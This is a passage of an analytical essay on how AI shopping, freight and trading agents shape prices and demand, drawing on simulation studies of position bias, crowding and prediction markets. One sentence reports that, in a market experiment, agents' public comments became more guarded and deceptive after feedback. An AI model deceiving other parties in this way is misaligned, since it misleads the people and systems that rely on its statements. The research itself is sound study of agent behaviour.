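An agent with no record of its principal relies entirely on its model prior. If the same model acts for thousands of people, they all get the same prior, and any mistake in it is a shared error that does not average out. Two sets of simulations show how this affects demand, one in a shop where prices don't react to what the agents buy and the other in a freight market where they do.

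### A shop for "a typical person"

*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) tested how AI agents from several companies choose products in ACES, a mock online shop. An agent sees a page with eight products of the same kind, in two rows of four, and puts one in the cart. The researchers tell it that the customer has no particular requirements and that it should judge what would suit "a typical person", so in the concert example's terms the weight on the person is zero.

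The agents shopped 1,000 times for each of eight kinds of product, from toothpaste to washing machines, while the products' positions on the page changed at random. They often bought the same few products and ignored others entirely.

That isn't necessarily a mistake. Suppose 60 percent of customers would prefer a plain desk lamp and 40 percent an adjustable one. An agent that can't tell which kind of customer it has does best by always buying the plain lamp. If every agent does this, 60 percent of customers get the lamp they prefer, but the maker of the adjustable lamp sells nothing. If the agents instead chose at random in the proportions 60 to 40, each maker's share of sales would match the share of customers who prefer its lamp. But only 52 percent of customers would get the lamp they prefer, so an agent that serves only its own customer has no reason to choose at random.

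Some of the agents' other habits are harder to defend. In a second experiment, the researchers randomly varied the products' positions, prices, ratings, review counts and badges. From the agents' choices they worked out how much a seller could raise its price without losing sales if it also got one of these advantages:

| Advantage | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
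| First row instead of second | 113% | 91% | 17% |
| "Overall Pick" badge from the shop | 92% | 65% | 138% |
| Rating 0.1 higher | 35% | 67% | 28% |
| Twice as many reviews | 19% | 37% | 17% |

Claude Sonnet 4 was as likely to choose a lamp priced at $64 in the first row as the same lamp at $30 in the second. The largest figures are extrapolations, because the experiment rarely doubled a price. But even much smaller effects would mean that the price a seller can charge depends partly on page layout.

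Telling the agents to ignore position made no significant difference with Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4.1, and only partly reduced the effect of position with Gemini 2.5 Flash. When the agents were also told to put price first, a 10 percent discount raised the odds of a purchase by 81 to 165 percent, depending on the model, compared with about 20 percent under the ordinary instructions. The "Overall Pick" badge also lost nearly all its influence. A single stated preference can therefore replace much of the agents' prior, but not their preference for certain positions.

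Shopping agents may replace too much of the buyer's own judgment. The MIT Media Lab tested 17 of them in over 80,000 experiments and found that they treated preferences such as a tight budget almost like strict rules. People were far less sensitive to such signals. A customer who mentions a tight budget might still pay $2 more for the toothpaste that doesn't hurt her gums.

The figures in the table are for models from 2025. In a poster on the newest version of the study, also titled *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues name Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview. Position still affects different models' choices in different ways, and agents are still less likely to choose a product labelled "sponsored" and more likely to choose one the shop promotes.

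Agents have improved on tasks with one right answer. When the eight products were identical except that one cost 1 percent less, Claude Sonnet 3.5 failed to choose it 64 percent of the time and Claude Sonnet 4 only 0.5 percent. The strong position effects remained, so better arithmetic doesn't seem to remove them. Nobody appears to have rerun ACES on models released in 2026. The closest work may be two 2026 studies that Ning cites, one on how seven models respond to sellers' cues and one on how eight models shop when the cost of information or the instructions change.

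### The same desk mat with a new title

Sellers can exploit the defaults that shopping agents share. In another ACES experiment, GPT-4.1 acted for one randomly chosen seller in each category. The model saw the page and the rivals' sales, then suggested a new product title without inventing any features.

On average, the new titles raised the seller's market share by 2.7 percentage points when Claude Sonnet 4 was buying, 4.8 points with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.6 points with GPT-4.1. But in three quarters of the cases the new title had no detectable effect, and in the rest it often had a large one.

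The seller of a desk mat, for example, added the word "Large" and moved "Non-Slip" and "Waterproof" closer to the front, without changing the mat or its price. The mat's share rose by 21.8 points with GPT-4.1 but only by 5.3 points with Claude Sonnet 4. With Gemini 2.5 Flash it rose by 2 points, which could be chance.

The new title may have given the agents useful information about the mat, and a clearer title can help human shoppers too. But people notice different words, so a title rewritten for them usually wins over only some, while a seller that finds the right words for a widely used model gains many customers at once, whatever kind of mat each needs. Only one seller in each category changed its title, though, and if all eight had done so, much of the gain might have cancelled out.

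### A model update as a demand shock

During the study, Google replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview with Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the researchers reran some of the experiments with the same products. The best-selling office lamp changed from a TORCHSTAR to a SUNMORY, and the best-selling toilet paper from Cottonelle to Angel Soft. The Fitbit Versa, a fitness watch, lost 25.1 percentage points of market share. Being in the top row of the page slightly reduced a product's odds of being chosen with the old version but raised them by about 80 percent with the new one.

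A demand shock is a sudden change in how much people will buy at a given price. It usually means that something has changed for the buyers, such as their incomes, their tastes or the weather. A model update can have the same effect on sales even when what buyers want hasn't changed.

Prices didn't respond to demand in ACES, but they probably would in a real shop. Suppose a watch has 40 percent of the market and an update cuts this to 15 percent. Judging by Gemini 2.5 Flash's sensitivity to price, the maker would have to lower its price by about 45 percent to win those sales back. Anyone who saw the price fall would conclude that people no longer liked the watch as much.

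This undermines Hayek's point that users of tin don't need to know why its price has risen. He could ignore the cause because every cause he considered was a real change in supply or in what people could do with tin, so using less was always the right response. But if the watch's price falls because of a software update, the manufacturer would want to know that, because just as many people would enjoy wearing one and making fewer may be the wrong response.

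It could often find out, because an update changes the sales of many unrelated products at once and the update's release date is usually public. Gradual changes are harder to spot. Between early August and late September 2025, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 behaved consistently in ACES, but Gemini 2.5 Flash came to favour the top row more strongly.

The size of the shock also depends on how many people use the model. If it makes a fifth of all purchases, a drop of 25 points among its users lowers total sales by only 5 points.

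### What different companies' models agree on

Competing models' errors may offset each other on page position, where the ACES models differed a good deal. But models from different companies share some other preferences.

*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on pairs of items with equivalent content but different sources, such as two news outlets, journals or online shops. Where models had strong preferences among the sources, their rankings were strongly correlated with one another. The preferences weren't arbitrary, since models chose Best Buy, an electronics chain, 97 percent of the time for electronics but only 51 percent for groceries. Models also had weaker preferences among shops than among news outlets. Still, a little-known shop with the same product at the same price could lose sales with several models at once, and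 telling models to disregard the source mostly didn't work.

Reusens, Goethals and Martens (2026) argue in *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* that demand from agents might be more uniform than demand from people because models learn from overlapping text, have similar designs, and tend to reproduce average patterns. They suggest that demand could become more varied if people used different models, if developers made the models' replies more random, or if each agent had a profile of its user. The paper is theoretical and doesn't test these measures.

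The used-car experiment is a partial counterexample, because prices varied at least as much between agents as between people. But each person had written instructions for those agents. Uniform demand is mainly a risk when agents know little about their principals, or know only what most principals have in common.

### Fifty shippers and one favourite carrier

In ACES, products never sell out, so it doesn't matter how many agents choose the same one. It does matter in the freight market that Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) simulated in *When Shippers Become Algorithms*. Every day for 30 days, language models chose among 20 trucking companies, or carriers, for 50 shippers with one load each. Most runs used GPT-5.4 mini, and others used Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash or a mixture.

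Each agent saw every carrier's price, customer rating, daily capacity and specialisation score. It also had one of five priorities, such as low cost or reliability, and a summary of its last five shipments. It ranked its top three carriers, and the load went to the highest-ranked one with enough room left, or to none if all three were full.

Prices changed once a day according to this rule:

new price = old price × [1 + 0.10 × (tons requested / capacity − 1)]

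The tons requested include loads the carrier had to turn away. Suppose a carrier can take 50 tons a day and charges 0.50 per ton per unit of distance. If shippers ask it to carry 300 tons, it takes 50 and turns away 250. The price rises by 10 percent for every 50 tons turned away, so it goes up by 50 percent, to 0.75. If requests drop to 100 tons the next day, the price still rises by another 10 percent, to 0.825.

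A carrier that gets no requests lowers its price by 10 percent a day until it reaches a floor just above its costs. With the numbers in the simulation, this takes five days and leaves the price 37 percent lower. Prices also have a ceiling of 1.5.

On the first day, up to 38 of the 50 agents, or 76 percent, made the same carrier their first choice. It had the lowest price of the highly reliable, established carriers, so each agent's choice was reasonable. But even the largest carrier had room for only about four average loads. When Ezaki and colleagues drew a new set of carriers, the most popular carrier changed, and in some sets the crowding was milder, with as few as 14 agents choosing the same one. Within each set, though, all three companies' models chose the same carrier most often.

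This may be close to a worst case, because the 50 agents' prompts differed only in their priorities and load details, while real firms would write their own instructions.

### How the crowd spread out

The crowding eased within days. On the first day, the three most popular carriers received an average of 79 percent of first choices. By the end of the month they received 42 percent, compared with the 18 percent expected if agents chose at random. In one run, the original favourite's price reached the ceiling by day 13, and its share of first choices fell from 74 percent to about 12 percent.

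Carriers with few or no reviews gained from this. One had a rating of 0.25 from four reviews, but its true reliability, hidden from the agents, was 0.90. After it had carried 81 loads, its rating was 0.84. Studies of human markets have found that newcomers can get stuck because buyers won't hire them without a record, which they can only get by being hired. Here they got work because the established carriers were full or expensive. This is a small success on the discovery test, since trading revealed reliability that no buyer had known about.

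Shippers paid for the adjustment through a higher average price, which rose from 0.53 to 0.96. Their surplus, the value of the service minus what they paid for it, fell by half.

Ezaki and colleagues also ran the market with slower price changes, using 0.05 or 0.02 instead of 0.10. The favourite lost popularity more slowly but ended the month with about the same share. They conclude that capacity limits spread the demand and that prices affect only how quickly it spreads.

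That seems a little too strong, because they didn't test fixed prices. If 37 average loads go to a single carrier, even the slowest rule raises that carrier's price by at least 15 percent overnight. Prices could therefore have contributed more to the result than the comparison suggests.

### What prices could not restore

Prices did sort the shippers by the little their agents knew about them. By the last week of one run, agents that prioritized cost paid 0.50 on average, while those that prioritized reliability paid 1.48. Their carriers' true reliability averaged 0.45 for the cost group and 0.88 for the reliability group.

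But in the simulation, every delivered load was worth 1.2 to its shipper, so the reliability group lost 0.28 on each unit it shipped at that price, almost as much as the 0.30 it would have lost by leaving a load behind. Higher reliability also didn't make delivery more likely, because the simulation used it only to generate reviews.

This result comes from how the simulation was set up. The prompt gave the agents no information about what a load was worth and required them to name three carriers every day. A human shipper facing a price of 1.48 might wait a day, use the railway or cancel the order. In the simulation, nobody could hold back a load, so prices could influence only which carrier took it. When space ran out, loads were left behind at random, so a load of medicine would have been as likely to stay behind as a load of gravel.

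The shippers also had no private reasons for preferring one carrier to another. To see why this matters, suppose there are 100 shippers and two carriers, each with room for 50 loads. Half the shippers would gain an extra $10 by using carrier A, perhaps because its drivers know their loading yards, and the other half would gain an extra $10 by using carrier B. If the shippers choose for themselves, both carriers end up charging the same price, every shipper gets the carrier that suits it, and the extra gains total $1,000.

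If every shipper instead uses an agent that lacks this information and values A $4 more than B, all the agents choose A at equal prices. A's price then rises until it is $4 above B's, when the agents are indifferent and both carriers can fill their trucks. This ends the crowding, but only about half the shippers end up with the carrier that suits them, so the extra gains are about $500. The $4 price difference comes from the model prior, so the carriers learn nothing about the shippers from it.

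Prices also respond less to change when agents do the choosing. Suppose 20 of the shippers who were better off with B move to yards that A's drivers know. If shippers choose for themselves, 70 of them now want one of A's 50 places, and A's price rises to $10 above B's. With the agents, the difference stays at $4.

Prices can correct a shared error about how much room a carrier has, because the carrier itself has to turn loads away, but they have no similar way to correct an error about what shippers need if the agents don't know those needs.

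### Showing the remaining capacity

Ezaki and colleagues tried four remedies for crowding, and only one had a clear effect. When the platform showed how much space each carrier had left that day, the final share of first choices going to the top three carriers fell from 46 percent to 29 percent. The shippers' surplus rose from 0.19 to 0.41. (The 46 percent comes from a larger set of runs than the 42 percent above.)

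Part of this improvement came out of the carriers' profits. The combined surplus of shippers and carriers rose by only 0.13, from 0.63 to 0.76, so if the figures are comparable, carriers lost the other 0.09 that shippers gained. The combined gain is still substantial, and it came from trucks carrying loads that would otherwise have stayed behind.

The display works because agents choose one after another. The first few can fill the favourite carrier, and the rest see that it is full and look elsewhere. A price could in principle have the same effect if it rose after every booking, but prices in the simulation changed only overnight, after the agents had crowded onto one carrier.

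Mixing the three companies' models had no clear effect. The top three carriers' share was 41 percent, compared with 46 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. With only five runs, a modest benefit remains possible, but models that favour the same carrier are unlikely to offset each other much. Keeping the list of carriers in a fixed order and showing how popular each carrier was had no clear effect either.

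Shorter lists also reduced crowding in some cases. With GPT-5.4 mini, the top three carriers' share was between 26 and 31 percent when each agent saw up to ten randomly chosen carriers, and 43 percent when each saw all 20. With Claude Haiku 4.5, their share stayed between 25 and 31 percent regardless of the list's length.

Hiding carriers would have a drawback in a real market that the simulation leaves out. A shipper with a good reason to use a particular carrier would not see it half the time on a list of ten. Showing the remaining capacity spreads demand without hiding any carriers.

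### Algorithmic monoculture

Algorithmic monoculture is the wide use of one algorithm, or of several very similar ones. In 2021, the computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed that when many decision makers adopt the same algorithm, they can end up worse off even if it is more accurate than what each of them used before, because they all make the same mistakes.

*Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two firms that hire from the same pool. Half of the applicants are highly productive, and each firm can hire a quarter of the pool. Each firm's AI reads either CVs or cover letters, which are equally informative but contain different random errors. Of the people the firms hire, 69 percent are highly productive if both AIs read the same type of document, compared with 73 percent if one reads CVs and the other reads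 cover letters.

When both firms' AIs read CVs, a good applicant with a poor CV gets no offer, but if one of them reads letters instead, it may pick her out. The firms then no longer compete for exactly the same people, so each can also demand a higher score and still fill its places. Together the two AIs use more of the available information, as Hayek wanted separate buyers in a market to do, although neither has become better at judging applicants.

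The firms would therefore gain if their AI systems deliberately chose different documents. To see whether models can do this, Ballestero and colleagues had people and 16 language models answer 12 open questions, such as naming any city in the world. One group just had to give a valid answer. A second was offered a reward for giving the same answer as an unseen partner, and a third for giving a different one. People could earn a $1 bonus, while the models were only told that they would receive a reward. The table shows how often two partners gave the same answer.

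| Partners | Any valid answer | Rewarded for matching | Rewarded for differing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |

Rewarding the models for differing cut their rate of agreement by more than half, but they still matched far more often than people did, and nearly twice as often as people who had no reason to differ. With the reward, two copies of DeepSeek-R1 matched 11 percent of the time, while two copies of Gemma3-27B matched 93 percent of the time. Pairing different models reduced agreement, but they still agreed 36 percent of the time when any valid answer would do.

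In their written reasoning, the models often identified the need to pick something obscure, but two copies that reason alike may well settle on the same obscure city. Telling a model that its partner was an identical copy made little difference. Models did better when they first listed many valid answers and then picked one at random. These tests date from November 2025, so newer models might do better.

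Naming a city is harder in one respect than choosing a carrier, because the partners can't see each other's answers. A freight agent that can see the remaining capacity doesn't have to guess what the others will do. This may explain why showing agents the remaining capacity helped more in the freight market than using a mixture of models did.

Agents also gave more varied answers when Ballestero and colleagues assigned them personal characteristics taken from the human participants. Such differences reduce crowding just as random ones do, but they carry knowledge only if they match the person the agent is acting for. In the lamp example, choosing at random produced the correct split of sales between the makers but gave only 52 percent of customers the lamp they preferred. Suppose each agent instead asks its customer one question, such as whether she reads at her desk, and the answer lets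 it choose the preferred lamp for 80 percent of customers. Sales would then split 56 to 44, close to the correct 60 to 40, and if more people started reading at their desks, the makers would see the change in their orders.

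## Prediction markets: whether agents can learn from prices

In the cases so far, agents mostly put knowledge into prices. Hayek's tin users also used the knowledge in prices, but this took little thought, since they only had to use less tin when it became more expensive. An investor deciding whether to open a new mine has a harder task. She needs to know whether the price is high because of a rumour, a flood or a lasting new use, so she has to infer what other people know from how they buy and sell. If AI agents can't do this, they could have all the relevant facts between them and still never combine them.

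### How an automatic market maker sets the price

In a prediction market, traders buy and sell shares in the answer to a question. A Yes share pays £1 if the answer is Yes and nothing otherwise, so a price of £0.75 implies a 75 percent chance of Yes. In *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, Galanis (2026) used such a market to test whether language models can learn from each other's trades.

The agents traded with an automatic market maker, a program that is always ready to buy or sell, so nobody has to wait for a partner. It sets the price by a formula:

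price of Yes = e^(0.01 × Y) / (e^(0.01 × Y) + e^(0.01 × N))

Y and N are the numbers of Yes and No shares it has sold. Each Yes share someone buys makes the next one slightly more expensive.

With this formula, a trader who cares only about her current trade does best by moving the price to her own estimate. Suppose the price is 0.50 and she thinks the chance of Yes is 75 percent. Buying until the price reaches 0.75 takes 110 shares and costs £69. She gains £41 if the answer is Yes and loses £69 if it is No, so by her estimate she gains £13 on average. If she stopped at 0.60 she would gain £8 on average, and if she went on to 0.90 only £4, because the last shares would cost more than she thinks they are worth. Other traders can therefore read her estimate from the price.

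### Three traders with one signal each

Agents in Galanis's markets traded on whether a company's profits would exceed 1 million. The answer depended on whether its sales were good or bad in countries A, B and C, with even odds for each. In the easiest version, the answer was Yes if sales were good in at least two countries. Three agents traded in turn, and each knew the result in one country.

Suppose sales are good in all three. The first agent knows only that A is good. There is a 75 percent chance that at least one of the other two is good, so the agent moves the price to 0.75. It would have moved the price to 0.25 if A had been bad, so the second agent can tell that A is good. The second agent also knows that B is good, so it moves the price to 1. Neither agent knew the answer beforehand, which is further evidence against the Mises Wire claim that agents with fixed objectives discover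 nothing.

For some securities, traders can't learn each other's information from the price. Suppose two traders each see the result of their own fair coin toss, and a share pays £1 if the coins match. Each trader thinks the chance of a match is 50 percent, whichever side her coin lands on. The price therefore stays at £0.50, even though the traders' combined information shows whether the coins match.

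A security is separable if traders can't get stuck like this. More precisely, there is no prior belief and price for which every trader's estimate is sure to equal the price while the security's value is still uncertain. The economist Michael Ostrovsky proved in 2012 that if a security is separable, trading among fully rational people always brings the price to the value implied by their pooled information, wherever the price starts and whether or not they plan ahead.

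All four securities Galanis used are separable, so the agents' reasoning is the most likely cause of a wrong final price. The theorem allows unlimited trading, while these markets lasted three, six or nine rounds with one trade in each. But perfect reasoners who cared only about the current trade would need just three rounds to reach the right price.

### From easy to very hard

In the medium and hard versions, the answer is Yes only if sales are good in all three countries. In the medium version, sales in C are bad, so the third agent knows the answer is No without looking at the price. In the hard version, sales are good in all three. The price should go from 0.25 to 0.50 to 1, and the third agent has to realise that a price of 0.50 means both other agents had good news.

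In the hardest version, the answer is Yes only if sales are good in exactly two countries, and each agent knows about two of the three. Sales are good in all three, so the correct price is 0. The agents should reason as follows:

1. The first agent knows that B and C are good but not whether A is, so it moves the price to 0.50. It would have chosen 0 if B and C had both been bad, so everyone now knows that at least one of them is good.
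2. The second agent knows that A and C are good but not whether B is, so it leaves the price at 0.50. If C had been bad, it would have known that B was good, and therefore the answer, and would have moved the price to 0 or 1. By doing nothing, it shows that C is good.
3. The third agent already knows that A and B are good. It now knows that C is too, so it moves the price to 0.

This is a version of the "dirty faces" puzzle, in which people have to use what others do or don't say to work out whether their own face is dirty. The models described the puzzle fairly accurately in separate conversations, but none seems to have recognised it while trading.

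Galanis ran a first wave of 1,772 markets in January 2026, with eight models in twelve teams of three. At the final price, the median probability of the correct answer was almost 1 in the two easier versions, 0.73 in the hard one and 0.5 in the hardest. In April, he ran 576 more markets with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which were then among the most capable models. The table shows the share of markets that ended within 0.1 of the correct price, within 0.1 of 0.5, or more than 0.9 from the correct price. The rest ended in between.

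| Version and wave | Correct | Near 0.5 | Confidently wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, January | 68.5% | 3.9% | 5.8% |
| Easy, April | 80.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Medium, January | 69.3% | 4.6% | 15.2% |
| Medium, April | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Hard, January | 44.0% | 8.3% | 26.4% |
| Hard, April | 51.4% | 8.3% | 18.8% |
| Very hard, January | 18.7% | 37.6% | 30.3% |
| Very hard, April | 16.7% | 66.0% | 10.4% |

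The perfect score in the medium version is weak evidence that agents can learn from prices, because the third agent always traded last and knew the answer from the start. The easy version is a better test, because agents that used only their own signals would have left the price at 0.75. In about four fifths of the April markets, the price instead got close to 1.

In the hard version, the agents' inference was real but unreliable. An agent that ignored the others would have set a price of 0.25, yet about half of the April markets ended near 1. But nearly a fifth ended near 0, slightly more than the 16.0 percent for the four most capable teams in January. The weakest teams' prices drifted towards 0.75 in both of the harder versions, although the correct price was 1 in one and 0 in the other. Galanis reasonably attributes their apparent success in the hard version to noisy trading.

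In the hardest version, 0.50 is the price that each agent's own signals imply. Many of the April markets ended at that price, which suggests that the newer models used their own signals but learned little from the other agents' trades. Ending at 0.50 is safer for the traders than being confidently wrong, but the price is just as useless to anyone who wants to learn the answer from it.

Each version used only one combination of signals, so we can't tell how general this result is. Without any signals, the chance that sales are good in exactly two of three countries is 37.5 percent. An agent that sees two pieces of good news is right to raise its estimate to 50 percent, but here that moved it further from the true answer. Agents that relied on their own signals might have done better with other combinations. Stronger models have also replaced all three models from the April wave.

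### Better models, public comments and feedback

Teams that scored higher on a general index of AI capability made smaller errors on average, mostly because fewer of their markets ended with a price that was badly wrong, such as one near 0 when the answer was Yes. Their median market was hardly more accurate.

An agent's profit rose by about £14 for each point of its own score and fell by about £11 for each point of its market's average score. An agent that improved by one point alone would gain about £10, because it would also raise the average by a third of a point. If all three agents in the market improved by a point, each would gain only about £3. Most of a principal's gain from a better agent would therefore come from the other traders, much as a better model in the office market gained at the expense of the other party to the deal.

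In half of the configurations, agents could post public comments. They could have solved any of these markets by honestly sharing their signals, but allowing comments had no detectable effect on accuracy. Galanis calculates that the experiment would probably have detected even a fairly small effect. The agents wrote about 84 words per trade in their private notes and only 40 in public.

The agents revealed more in rounds 3, 6 and 9, even in markets that they knew would last nine rounds. The study's design listed 3, 6 and 9 rounds as the possible market lengths, so the agents may have been reacting to those numbers rather than to how much trading they had left. An agent loses nothing by revealing its signal after its last trade, but the agents that traded first and second were hardly more open at that point. Telling agents to plan ahead made no clear difference to accuracy either.

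Galanis gave the agents a summary of the first wave's results before running another 1,728 markets. Their accuracy didn't improve, and their comments became more guarded and deceptive. But the summary contained general findings, such as that complex markets are less accurate and that comments make no difference, which don't explain how to read a price. Showing agents their own past trades next to the correct answers would be a better test of whether they can learn.

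### How well human traders do

People also find this kind of reasoning hard. Galanis cites experiments in which most people managed no more than two steps of reasoning about what others know. But no people traded in his markets, so his conclusion that the agents have a similar limit rests on a comparison between different games.

The classic experiment on human traders is reported in Plott and Sunder's *Rational Expectations and the Aggregation of Diverse Information in Laboratory Security Markets* (1988). Each share's payout depended on which of three outcomes occurred. The experimenters told half the traders that one of the two wrong outcomes would not occur, and told the rest that the other would not, so together the traders had enough information to identify the right one.

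Corgnet, Deck and colleagues (2019), in *Reconsidering Rational Expectations and the Aggregation of Diverse Information*, explain how the price could reveal a share's true value. Suppose a share is worth 50, 240 or 490, each equally likely, and the true value is 50. Traders who know it isn't 240 value the share at 270, the average of 50 and 490. Those who know it isn't 490 value it at 145. A trader who knew it wasn't 50 would pay up to 365. If nobody will pay 300, nobody has that last clue, so the value must be 50.

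Prices came close to this ideal when a share paid every trader the same amount, but they hardly combined the traders' information at all when a single share paid different traders different amounts. One likely reason is that a high bid could mean either that the bidder had good news or just that the share was worth more to her. Trading a separate share for each outcome solved the problem, and Plott and Sunder suspected this was because traders could more easily tell what motivated others.

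In Galanis's markets, a Yes share paid the same to everyone, so agents could treat a purchase as a sign that the buyer had information. But people nearly always value ordinary goods differently. A higher bid for a babysitter could come from an emergency, a richer family or a default that many agents share. An agent that can learn from prices in markets like Galanis's may still be unable to tell these causes apart.

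Even the successes of 1988 may be less reliable than they seemed. When Corgnet and colleagues repeated the two successful designs with four times as much data, they didn't find the same strong evidence. In a later paper, *When Do Security Markets Aggregate Dispersed Information?*, they found robust aggregation with a different mix of features, but concluded that aggregation is fragile and should be expected only in limited circumstances.

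Page and Siemroth (2021), in *How much information is incorporated in financial asset prices?*, estimated how much of traders' information reached the price in laboratory markets (664 of them, according to Galanis). Prices reflected almost all public information but less than half of the private information. So it would be unfair to expect agents to aggregate information perfectly. They might even do better than people in markets as simple as Galanis's easy version, but only a study with both in the same market could show this.

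### Who pays for finding things out

There is also a theoretical reason not to expect perfect prices. Macrosynergy's *Information inefficiency in market experiments* explains that if prices fully reflected everything traders knew, nobody would pay to acquire new information just to trade on it. This is now called the Grossman-Stiglitz paradox, and it comes from the economists Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz's 1980 paper "On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets".

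Suppose it costs £10,000 to survey the wheat fields before a harvest. If the price adjusted completely as soon as anyone knew that the harvest would be poor, a trader who had paid for the survey would have to buy at the same price as one who hadn't, and would be £10,000 worse off. Nobody would then survey the fields, so the price couldn't reflect what a survey would have found. Research is worthwhile only if prices leave some profit for the people who do it.

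Galanis's market maker pays for information with a subsidy. If the price starts at 0.50 and ends at the correct answer, the market maker loses £69 to the traders as a group. His agents were also given their signals, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have made an effort to find information themselves.

A shopping agent's research includes asking its principal questions, which takes the principal's time. An agent that sees other families paying $65 for a sitter can guess that its own family would pay about the same. The guess may be sensible, but if most agents guessed instead of asking, the price would increasingly reflect their guesses about each other, as it did when the concert agents learned from agents' bids.

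Evidence from stock markets suggests a real danger that algorithmic trading discourages people from gathering new information. Weller (2018), in *Does Algorithmic Trading Reduce Information Acquisition?*, studied 54,879 stock-quarters, each covering one company's shares for three months. For each standard deviation increase in algorithmic trading, prices contained 9 to 13 percent less information, as much as a month before scheduled announcements. Economists usually associate algorithmic trading with more efficient prices. Both can be true if algorithms quickly spread what somebody has already discovered but leave less profit for the person who discovered it.

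*Long Run Growth of Financial Data Technology* (Farboodi and Veldkamp, 2019) describes a common concern that better technology leads traders to extract other people's information instead of producing their own. Public information can have a similar effect. In a laboratory market (Ruiz-Buforna, Camacho-Cuena and colleagues, 2020, *Overweighting of public information in financial markets*), releasing a public signal reduced traders' demand for information and made prices less informative, mainly because the signal had too much influence on prices.

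Language models could also have the opposite effect. The algorithms in Weller's data mostly predate them, and a model that can read a thousand company reports overnight makes research much cheaper, so traders need less profit to justify it. But this applies mainly to published facts, and it doesn't reduce the cost of finding out that a grandmother is in hospital.

### Public questions and private signals

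AI systems have become very good at forecasting from public information. Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs tournaments in which bots answer questions such as how many vehicles Tesla will deliver in a quarter. Many of the bots search the news and then use language models to estimate probabilities.

Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, statistically indistinguishable from a tie. The gap was 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 in spring 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute also finds, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, that AI is probably level with the best human forecasters, though it last collected the humans' predictions in 2024.

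These results don't conflict with Galanis's. In the spring tournament, Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts to stop the bots from copying them, so the bots' success doesn't show whether they could have learned from the professionals' behaviour. In Galanis's markets, agents had no news to search and could learn the missing facts only from one another.

Adding more bots made the forecasts worse. The ten best bots nearly tied with the professionals, but a team of all 274 scored 12.08 points below them. Hayek argued that a market gains from having more people because each knows something different. Bots that read the same news may add little except their own errors. The team forecasts for yes-or-no questions were also medians, which count a poor bot as much as a good one. A market could do better because bad forecasters lose money and can then trade less, but no method of combining forecasts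 can supply a private fact that none of the bots has.

### Signals that agents had to guess

The experimenter gave the agents in Galanis's markets their private facts, as with Gode and Sunder's random traders. Galanis's agents had to infer what other agents knew but not what any principal wanted. An agent shopping for a person usually has to infer both, and its private information may be wrong.

Suppose each agent in the easy version has guessed its signal, with an 80 percent chance of being right. All three signals are good, and everyone knows how reliable they are. The first agent should now move the price to 0.65 instead of 0.75, the second to 0.80 instead of 1, and the third to about 0.90. The price still combines everything the agents know, but it stops short of 1 because they know less.

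This works only if the agents' mistakes are independent. If the agents use the same model, their signals might be either all right or all wrong. When all three signals are good, the answer is then Yes only if they are right, so the correct final price is 0.80, the chance that they are right. Agents that treat the signals as independent would still move the price to 0.90. Reading each other's trades better wouldn't help them, because the trades reveal each signal but not that all three have the same source.

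A prediction market also has a final answer. When the company publishes its profits, agents that misjudged them lose money, and their developers can see which estimates were wrong. But nobody publishes the most a family would have paid for a babysitter. An agent that bids $45 for parents who would now pay $100 fails to get a sitter, and its records look the same as if $45 had been their limit.
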